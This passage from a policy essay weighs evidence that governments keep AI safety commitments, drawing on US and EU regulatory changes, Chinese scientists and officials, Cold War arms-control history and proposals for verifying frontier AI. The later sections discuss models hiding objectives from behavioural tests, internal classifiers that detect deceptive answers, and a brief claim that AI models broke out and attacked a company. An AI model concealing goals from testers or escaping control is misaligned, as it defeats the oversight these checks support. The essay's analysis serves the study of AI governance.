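| Federal testing institute | Still exists, with its third name, no permanent leader and no new publications |
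| Voluntary testing of companies' models | Continues, with more companies and an emphasis on security |

The measures that survived were mostly ones that Trump's officials also had a use for. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends looking for such overlaps, such as a government's ability to monitor AI, which also appeals to officials who care about innovation or national security. Such an overlap helps explain why testing has continued under an administration whose vice president told the Paris summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". But the only measure in the table that compelled developers to do anything is gone, and the remaining testing depends on their consent.

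State laws are harder for a president to remove. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. However, the law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and notes that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### How the European Union moved its deadlines

The European Union put its commitment in a statute with a series of deadlines. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start applying two years later. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

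In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a bill to amend the Act and postpone some of those rules. The bill needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a first set of amendments in March, an agreement with the Council in May, and a final vote on 16 June. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

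The whole process took eight months, while Trump needed one signature. Several veto players had slowed the change down, but they could not prevent it once they all wanted it. These are the dates now in force, most of which the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Practices banned by the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
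| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two additional banned practices | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus therefore left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, and those rules are the most relevant to loss of control. Citing the postponement as proof that Europe had given up on frontier safety would be misleading.

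### When postponement is a bad sign

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were not ready. The standards will explain how to meet the Act's general requirements, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. Data Protection Report (2026) says the new dates will give the standards committee time to publish them. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, because without standards a careful company might spend a lot on the wrong safeguards.

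The Commission also had a motive that will remain after the standards are finished. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links the omnibus to a wider drive to make European companies more competitive by cutting regulation.

The Commission's original proposal would have tied the delay more closely to its official reason. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk rules would have applied six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in force. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. These are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

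Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of committed legislatures would postpone a rule when the standards were missing, and that 90% of uncommitted ones would. A listener who had thought the EU 50% likely to be committed should lower that estimate to 40% after such a postponement. Now suppose the standards are published in good time and the EU postpones the rule again. If only 10% of committed legislatures would do that, but 60% of uncommitted ones would, the estimate should fall to 10%.

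A government can also create its own excuse for delay by neglecting the preparations. The EU chose the original deadline, and most member states were late in naming the offices that would help to enforce the Act. This suggests at least a lack of capacity. It would be a worse sign if officials let the standards fall behind schedule again, because they would then be causing the problem that justified the delay.

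Even a justified postponement makes the next deadline less believable. By the time the EU published its amendment, nine days before the August deadline, companies that took the date seriously had already spent money preparing. Companies that had counted on a delay were better off. If more companies count on one next time, few will be ready in December 2027, and the EU will have a stronger reason to postpone again. The EU could discourage this by publishing the standards well ahead of the deadline and refusing any further extension to companies that had ignored them.

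## What the convictions of individual scientists show

A promise is more likely to last if people inside the country want the government to keep it. Scientists seem likely to want this, because many of them warn about AI in public, and some also advise their governments. Foreigners therefore often reason that if a country's leading scientists fear an AI catastrophe, its government will act to prevent one.

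MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) comes close to this reasoning. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected statements by the Chinese government and by "prominent figures" and presented them all as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI. The statements by Xi Jinping and a vice premier at least show what the leadership is willing to say, which a professor's statement does not.

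A professor's fear about AI predicts policy only if the professor is sincere and reaches someone with power. That person must then agree, or at least find the advice useful, and the government must change what it does even though some ministries and companies will object. Suppose an observer puts the chances of these four conditions at 90%, 60%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is about 11%, and becoming certain that the professor was sincere would raise it only to 12%. Foreigners who meet scientists at conferences mostly learn whether they are sincere, which was seldom the main doubt.

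### Scientists who mean it

Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is probably the best-known Chinese scientist worried about AI. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), lists this among several strong warnings he has made inside China, so he was not simply telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

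Others took up the subject before it brought them attention. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Huang Tiejun of Peking University was writing about advanced AI in 2015, eight years before the first international summit on AI safety.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety is the main meeting place for Chinese and Western scientists with these worries. Yao started the series in October 2023 with Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing they called for red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

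The London statement of April 2026, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is more practical. The signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger tests and delay a release, and to put these in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. They said delays were particularly important for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take such a model back.

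That last point was awkward for the Chinese signatories, since China's developers are among the leading publishers of downloadable models. A year earlier, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who works with several of these scientists, had taken a position closer to China's commercial interests. Singer and colleagues describe an article in which she disagreed with Bengio and argued that open models have safety advantages because outsiders can find their faults. A scientist who supports a policy that would hurt his own country's industry is probably sincere, but nobody at the London meeting could commit a government to the compact.

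### The people foreigners do not meet

Even if every scientist at a safety dialogue is sincere, they may not be typical. Organisers invite people who are interested in safety, and those people have to want to come. Chinese academics often also need their employer's permission to travel abroad.

Suppose Ruritania has 1,000 senior AI researchers, of whom 100 fear a catastrophe. Thirty of the worried researchers attend dialogues abroad, as do ten of the other 900. A foreigner at the dialogues will find that 75% of the Ruritanians there are worried, and may assume that most of Ruritania's senior AI researchers are too, when only 10% are.

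Readers can also easily count the same people several times. Yao helped to start the dialogues, worked on China's AI safety association and co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks. His Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan also worked on the association and co-wrote the article, and he signed two of the dialogues' early statements. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, briefed the UN Security Council and contributed to the International AI Safety Report. A foreign reader who finds a Chinese name on every document might conclude that the concern is widespread, even though much of the evidence comes from a small group.

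Tsinghua is prominent in less technical meetings too. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) followed separate talks in Munich that Tsinghua's security centre, which Fu leads, held with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. These talks may be useful, but they add little independent evidence about what the rest of China thinks.

The selection can also hide worried people. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". If she is right, some Chinese scientists may share Yao's fears without saying so, and their silence is poor evidence that they are content.

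In a country with so much censorship, the state's willingness to let Yao speak suggests that officials do not regard the subject as forbidden. But it is weak evidence of commitment, because a government gives up nothing by letting a famous professor warn about extinction, and it gains goodwill and invitations abroad.

### China's AI safety association

Some of these scientists now have an official platform. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, and its leaders describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, trace the association to a small group that included Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu.

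The idea gained support in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference spoke in favour of a national institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The association settled this contest by including most of the main contenders. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

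Its links to the state are real but hard to define. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the three Carnegie researchers, reports that Fu said the founders had government support and that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed it. Xue advises the State Council, and Xi has written Yao a public letter of praise, which is more access than most members of an ordinary lobby group have.

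The association has far more access than power. In 2025 it had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees. It does not test frontier models or regulate anyone. Some of its members run tests, including on whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese one.

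Singer and colleagues conclude that the founders are probably sincere in their concern, but that the government backed them mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The lack of a Chinese website supports this view of the government's motive, since an organisation that meant to change how Chinese developers behave would presumably want them to read about its work. A budget for testing models would be much better evidence of domestic influence, especially if developers had to cooperate.

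The association's record with companies is mixed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that one of the association's members had released. The commitments closely followed the pledges that developers had made in Seoul. When companies renewed the commitments under the association's name in July 2025, DeepSeek was not among them. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

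### What officials with authority say

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which combines foreign espionage with political policing at home. In September 2026 he published an essay on AI in a journal of the CAC, the agency that reviews chatbots before launch. He listed six kinds of risk, starting with political security. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports Chen's fear that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest.

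Chen and the scientists in London both warned about cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. The scientists put cyberattacks first but also warned about loss of control. That risk is absent from the list in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), which ranges from espionage and data leaks to foreign restrictions on technology and changes in warfare.

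In Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen calls innovation the main driving force and security the baseline, and he does not propose slowing down. His proposals include a platform to monitor AI risks, more research on Chinese chips and software, and faster work on laws that cover AI research as well as its use. A law on research could matter a great deal for loss of control, because the current filing rules exempt models that a company is still testing. A foreign safety researcher might therefore find this proposal more useful than Chen's reasons for it.

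His essay is better evidence of official priorities than a speech to foreign visitors, because he was writing in Chinese for people who run the system. But it is still one minister's view, and a head of state security would probably put political threats first because of his job.

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow frontier development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. The following Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

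Guo may mainly have been rejecting Amodei's claim about China. In English it sounds as though he was dismissing the dangers of AI, but the Chinese is less clear. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026) quotes him as objecting to people who spread "threat narratives". CCTV, the state broadcaster, described the question he was answering as one about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat to the United States. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) interprets his response as a demand for an equal part in setting standards.

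Guo's statement is therefore weak evidence that Beijing thinks AI is safe, and better evidence that Beijing will not support a slowdown proposed by an American who also wants to keep China behind. Yao's warnings would not have helped a foreigner predict this position.

### Who holds power in Beijing

Lee, who works for a Washington group that promotes American competitiveness, argues that China's main debate is about how to combine fast adoption with political control. She sorts the relevant bodies roughly like this:

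| Main concern | Bodies | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information, data and social order | Ministry of State Security, CAC | Investigate people, review models, enforce content rules |
| Fast adoption | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry, local governments | Carry out the AI+ plan, build data centres |
| Frontier risk | Parts of the science ministry, Shanghai AI Laboratory, academics | Set ethics rules, test models, publish frameworks, give advice |

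The groups overlap. The industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules, and the CAC supervises the standards body whose safety framework recognises loss of control and biological risks. They all answer to the same Party leadership. Still, Lee judges that the people concerned about frontier risk have much less authority than the other two groups.

Scientists' access to the state is hard to interpret because the groups working on AI safety overlap with those promoting AI. Two of the AI safety association's member organizations belong to the industry ministry, which wants rapid adoption. Singer and colleagues suggest that one of them, which has little experience of AI, may be there to argue for development. A scientist could meet officials regularly and still mostly see those whose job is to speed up AI adoption.

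### Where expert language reached the leadership

The case for taking Chinese experts seriously is that their language has reached official documents. In 2021 Xue chaired an advisory committee under the science ministry that published ethical norms, which included keeping AI under human control. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed that session, warned three months later that AI might escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference.

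At the same conference in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for much the same monitoring and emergency systems. It was his first known mention of loss of control over AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) repeated that AI must remain under human control. In November the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of Carnegie considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

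This is good evidence that somebody with authority is listening. Zheng's briefing is especially informative because it shows a particular expert in front of the people who set policy. But none of this shows that the leaders share the experts' fears. DigiChina's contributors doubt that Xi was worried about alignment in the sense safety researchers mean. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before his speech used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. Some readers also take the November article as the journal's own view, and that article does not call for a slowdown.

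Experts may not have caused the change either. By the time *Qiushi* published its warning, OpenAI's models had already broken out and attacked another company, which might have alarmed officials who had never heard of Yao. The last link is the weakest, because there is no known case of China delaying a leading company's model over loss of control.

China's record on climate change suggests how long that link can take to form. Chan (2026) points out in *How China became climate-pilled* that China was a founding member of the UN's scientific panel on climate in 1988, but resisted firm limits on its emissions for many years. Chan dates the turning point to the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years on a national assessment, published in 2006, which found that droughts and other changes were already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean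 technology central to its five-year plan.

Chinese leaders had other reasons to like solar panels, since China imports a lot of oil and gas. Chan replies that a country interested only in energy security would not be trying so hard to move away from its abundant coal. Even so, an official study of harm to China seems to have done more than decades of foreign warnings. A comparable study of AI, involving both the security and industry ministries, would be a better sign than another statement from the dialogues. Chinese policymakers may not yet see the need for one, because they mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

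### The advice that Truman rejected

Scientists can have excellent access to a government and still fail to persuade it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to launch an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which was established by law, and its members included Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics.

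All eight members present opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in the General Advisory Committee's report of 30 October 1949. Six of them wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but suggested inviting other countries to join the United States in promising not to build one. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test if a country broke the promise.

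The commission itself voted three to two against the programme. President Harry Truman then asked a committee of three senior officials for advice. When they met him on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, according to a later account by R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. The meeting took about seven minutes. American scientists tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, and Soviet scientists tested theirs in 1953 and 1955.

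A Soviet diplomat who had read the October report might have wrongly expected American restraint. The advisers were sincere and had a formal right to be heard, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. But the military and influential members of Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb. Other eminent physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted it too, so Truman could follow scientific advice whichever way he decided. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after hearings that examined, among other things, his opposition to the bomb.

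### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

Scientists did better on missile defence. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At a 1964 meeting in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Many Soviet participants disagreed. As late as 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended such systems to President Lyndon Johnson, saying they saved lives. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each of them to two small defensive sites.

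Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, credits a community of American strategists and scientists with developing the idea, persuading officials in Washington and then spreading it to the Soviet Union, partly through Pugwash. Matthew Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, describes how well-connected Soviet scientists took the argument to their own government. In an earlier article, *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995), he explains why this could work in a closed system. Few outsiders could reach the Soviet leaders, but if the leaders accepted an idea, hardly anyone could stop them carrying it out. The same may be true of China, where few people compete with Yao and Zheng for access to the leadership, and Xi has few people to persuade.

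The treaty had other causes besides the scientists. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, and the US Senate had split 50–50 in 1969 over whether to block the American system. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that American engineers would build a better one. Scientists with access to leaders did not always influence them. Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, asked in 1967 for permission to support limits on missile defence in print, and the leadership refused. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left it.

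In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee wanted the United States to hold back from developing a decisive weapon, the hydrogen bomb, just after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. In 1972 both governments agreed to limit their missile defenses, which were costly and unreliable, and each could use satellites to check on the other. Soviet scientists who had heard the American case could also tell their leaders that the proposal was not necessarily a trick.

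By this standard, AI scientists should expect much more success with the London proposals on terrorists and criminals than with a slowdown of frontier development, even if they believe equally strongly in both. The London proposals are closer to the missile treaty, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a gang shuts down a hospital. A slowdown is closer to the hydrogen bomb, because each government thinks it might lose a decisive technology, and satellite images cannot show what a data centre is being used to train.

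### Western scientists and their governments

A Chinese official who judged the United States by its scientists would make the same mistake. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, along with many leading American researchers. In September 2026 the heads of three leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown. But Trump described efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and wrote before his meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Lee reports.

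Company leaders have more influence in Washington than most professors, because the government depends on their companies' products. If they could not get a slowdown, a foreign government should not take the worries of Berkeley professors as a sign that one is coming. Trump did say in November that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but nothing suggests that scientists persuaded him.

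American scientists also disagree with one another, as they did in 1949. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. A president who wants to move fast can find a distinguished scientist to support him. At least these disputes are public in the United States, so a foreigner can see that the worried scientists do not speak for everyone.

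The dialogues also draw an unrepresentative group of Westerners. If Yao and Zhang came home from London and reported that the West was ready for a legal compact, they would mislead Beijing about as badly as a Western visitor who returned from Tsinghua expecting China to slow down. Participants on both sides could learn much more about each other's governments by asking which official read a scientist's last memo, and which rule changed afterwards, than by asking how frightened the scientist is.

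## Hidden violations and the limits of public evidence

Statements, audits, enforcement cases and procurement notices reveal little about a violation that a government has deliberately hidden.

### What public records miss

The most worrying gap in public evidence is that it can miss a secret programme. The Pentagon's list of its AI activities is classified, and a civilian auditor can't know what an intelligence agency trains on its own computers. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from the seismic waves it produces, but they have no comparable way to tell what is being trained in a data centre.

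Evaluations can also stay hidden. The American federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has found nothing worrying, a serious fault that the developer fixed, or a serious fault that the developer ignored.

Restraint often leaves no public record, as when a minister privately persuades a company to delay a model or officials drop a weapons project before it has a budget. China does not publish refusals under its filing system, so it may have delayed a leading company's model over concerns about loss of control without outsiders hearing of it. But observers should make only a modest allowance for unseen restraint, because a government that wants foreigners to trust it has good reason to mention such a delay, although it may prefer not to admit how dangerous the model was.

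Governments do not always expose each other's violations either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually "loath to call out" cheating because it wants to protect the agreement. A state may also stay silent because revealing its evidence could make future cheating harder to detect, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The lack of a public accusation from rival governments is therefore only weak evidence that a government has kept an AI promise.

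### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed at once and became one of the treaty's three official custodians, alongside the United States and Britain. In April 1974, it created an agency called Biopreparat to develop the banned weapons.

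Biopreparat was nominally a civilian organisation. It employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people, and by 1988 it had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities. By one estimate, its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in ten months. But it also came to control Soviet production of vaccines and antibiotics, so its staff could truthfully give innocent answers to many questions about their work.

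Some signs were public. In 1975 an American newspaper reported that satellites had photographed suspicious plants. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biology facility. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Reports of an accident reached the Russian émigré press, and in 1980 the American government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials were still defending the meat story in 1988, and several American experts found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

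Even an observer who had interpreted Sverdlovsk correctly would have learned little about Biopreparat, because the facility there belonged to the defence ministry. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described it as ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to let in foreign inspectors, who toured four sites in 1991. Their hosts met them with denials and evasions, and they found sterile production tanks and laboratories without equipment. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kanatzhan Alibekov, moved to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

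The convention had done little to prevent this. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Mistrust may have made matters worse, since Alibekov later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too.

Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers to expose secret AI projects. It had tens of thousands of employees, yet 15 years passed before a senior one reached the West and talked. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people. On the other hand, many AI researchers have worked abroad or have friends at rival companies, which was not true of most Soviet microbiologists.

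### What a clean record is worth

Suppose 20 out of 100 governments are secretly breaking a promise, and investigators have a 30% chance of catching each one. They catch six. The other 14 have clean records, as do the 80 honest governments, so 14 of the 94 governments with clean records, or about 15%, are cheating. If investigators find nothing on a particular government, an observer who initially thought it 20% likely to be cheating should therefore lower that estimate only to about 15%.

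If investigators instead had a 90% chance of catching each violator, they would catch 18 and miss two. Only two of 82 clean records, or about 2%, would then belong to cheats. These figures are invented, and they assume that investigators never accuse an honest government. The calculation is Bayes' rule applied to a search that finds nothing, and can be written as

chance of cheating after a clean search = *v*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*v*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *v*)],

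where *v* is the chance of a violation before the search and *d* is the chance of detecting one.

Repeating a search for violations adds little evidence unless the investigators get new access, better instruments or a new source. If each year had offered an independent 30% chance of catching the Soviet Union, 15 years without a discovery would have reduced a 20% estimate of the probability of a violation to about 0.1%. But the chances were not independent, because investigators who did not know where to look in 1975 mostly still did not know in 1985.

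The chance of detection, *d*, also depends on what the government promises. Anyone with an internet connection can test whether a public chatbot refuses to help with weapons. But if a government promises not to train a dangerous model in a military laboratory, *d* may be close to zero, and outsiders then learn almost nothing from a clean record.

### From a goal to a checkable claim

States use verification to make hidden violations more likely to be detected. In their study of arms control agreements, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that the strength of verification depends on how many kinds of inspection there are, how much inspectors may see and whether they are independent of the parties. It also matters whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that developers' reports about themselves are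 no substitute for verification.

The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country could check.

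For example, Ruritania and a rival might agree to "slow the development of dangerous AI". Nobody can inspect a slowdown, but Ruritania could claim that "from March to May, the 20,000 chips at this data centre ran only registered models and trained no new ones". The rival could check this because it specifies a place, a period and an activity. The claim is much narrower than the goal, since it does not cover other data centres or show that the registered models are safe. Negotiators would therefore need a set of such claims that together covered most of what worried them.

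Some claims concern how developers build models rather than how many chips they use. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) imagines the United States and China agreeing on several rules, which might include requiring developers to keep a model's written reasoning in a form that people can monitor.

### Three ways to check

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Examples from other research suggest roughly this division:

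| Approach | What it can establish | How mature it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, by inspectors, auditors or protected whistleblowers | What equipment is on a site, and whether records and staff accounts agree | Familiar from arms control, but new for AI rivals | What the computers are calculating |
| Proof, using cryptography or secure chips | That a particular program or test ran on a particular model | Usable now for less sensitive work | Computers outside the scheme, and whether the test was a good one |
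| Infrastructure, using chips, networks and data centres | Where large groups of chips are, and whether they ran the declared work | Mostly proposals and early technology | Smaller sites, and whether permitted work is safe |

Inspectors need technical help because they can't see a computation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But it also warns that, without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

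Confidential computing is one such tool. A chip keeps data sealed while processing it and can certify which program it ran, so a tester can get a result without seeing the developer's secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has piloted this approach with Britain's AI institute and Anthropic. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that developers and testers could use it at scale today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that it works at a limited scale for less sensitive computations, but that extremely sensitive ones would need heavy investment in security. Both could be right, because a friendly government testing a willing company can rely on the chip's manufacturer, while China might not want to rely on an American chip to certify what an American laboratory had done.

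Cankaya proposes avoiding that problem by having devices on a data centre's network record the work and computers supplied by each side repeat part of it. The two sides would then compare the results in confidence. This could show that declared work ran as declared, even if neither side trusted the other's chips. Researchers are still debating the design, and states have not used it.

Some Chinese experts also want technical checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written at Tsinghua University, Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong notes that modern cryptography can prove to an outside party that something happened without revealing a model's weights. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as a good subject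 for joint work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the two governments can now agree on binding rules with "real teeth" and recommends separate, parallel steps instead. These views are compatible because researchers can develop the tools before governments agree on what to check.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these mechanisms, lists several unanswered questions. It relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and it does not establish whether they could detect a smaller one. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, or what should happen after somebody finds a violation.

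That last omission is serious, because catching a government cheating does not force it to stop. In April 2002, a decade after Alibekov's account, the American government declined to certify that Russia was complying with the biological weapons treaty. This decision hampered America's own programme to reduce the threat from Russia's weapons, according to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002).

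### What a passed test can prove

Even conclusive proof that a government tested a model is only as useful as the test itself. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that regulators now expect too much of tests that look only at a model's behaviour.

Behavioural tests work well for some claims. If a model writes working attack code during a test, the tester knows that it can. Tests can also measure bias, or how well a model handles specified changes in its inputs. But passing a test cannot prove a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals such an objective during testing would also pass.

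Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to gather the evidence a rule calls for and the access independent testers have. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and found that none of their seven main cases fully matched what testers can do. They judge that better access could close the gap for the European Union's AI Act, but not yet for California's SB 53. That law still asks developers to address catastrophic risks but omits the independent safety assessments that an earlier, vetoed bill would have required.

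Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to examine what happens inside models. In one experiment they cite, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But the researchers who ran the experiment had access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that methods for interpreting models are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

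They argue convincingly that passing a behavioural test is not proof, but it can still be evidence. The test is another search with some chance of detection. If it exposed hidden objectives 30% of the time, a pass would lower the estimated chance that a model has one from 20% to about 15%, as in the earlier calculation. But nobody knows the true detection rate. Researchers can measure it on models in which they have planted a hidden objective, but a naturally occurring one might be harder to find. The internal methods have the same problem, so a 95% detection rate in an experiment does not guarantee 95% in a national testing programme. Officials who announce that a model "passed" should say which claim they tested and how often the test catches known failures.

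### Why honest states may keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when doing so would save both sides money, because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A state could relieve its rival's fear of secret cheating by opening its territory, but it often refuses because the same access could help an enemy plan an attack, recruit spies or find other weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman therefore consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete.

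In their model, an agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must have a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If *t* is the chance of detection that a given level of access provides, the agreement can work only if

*t*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>.

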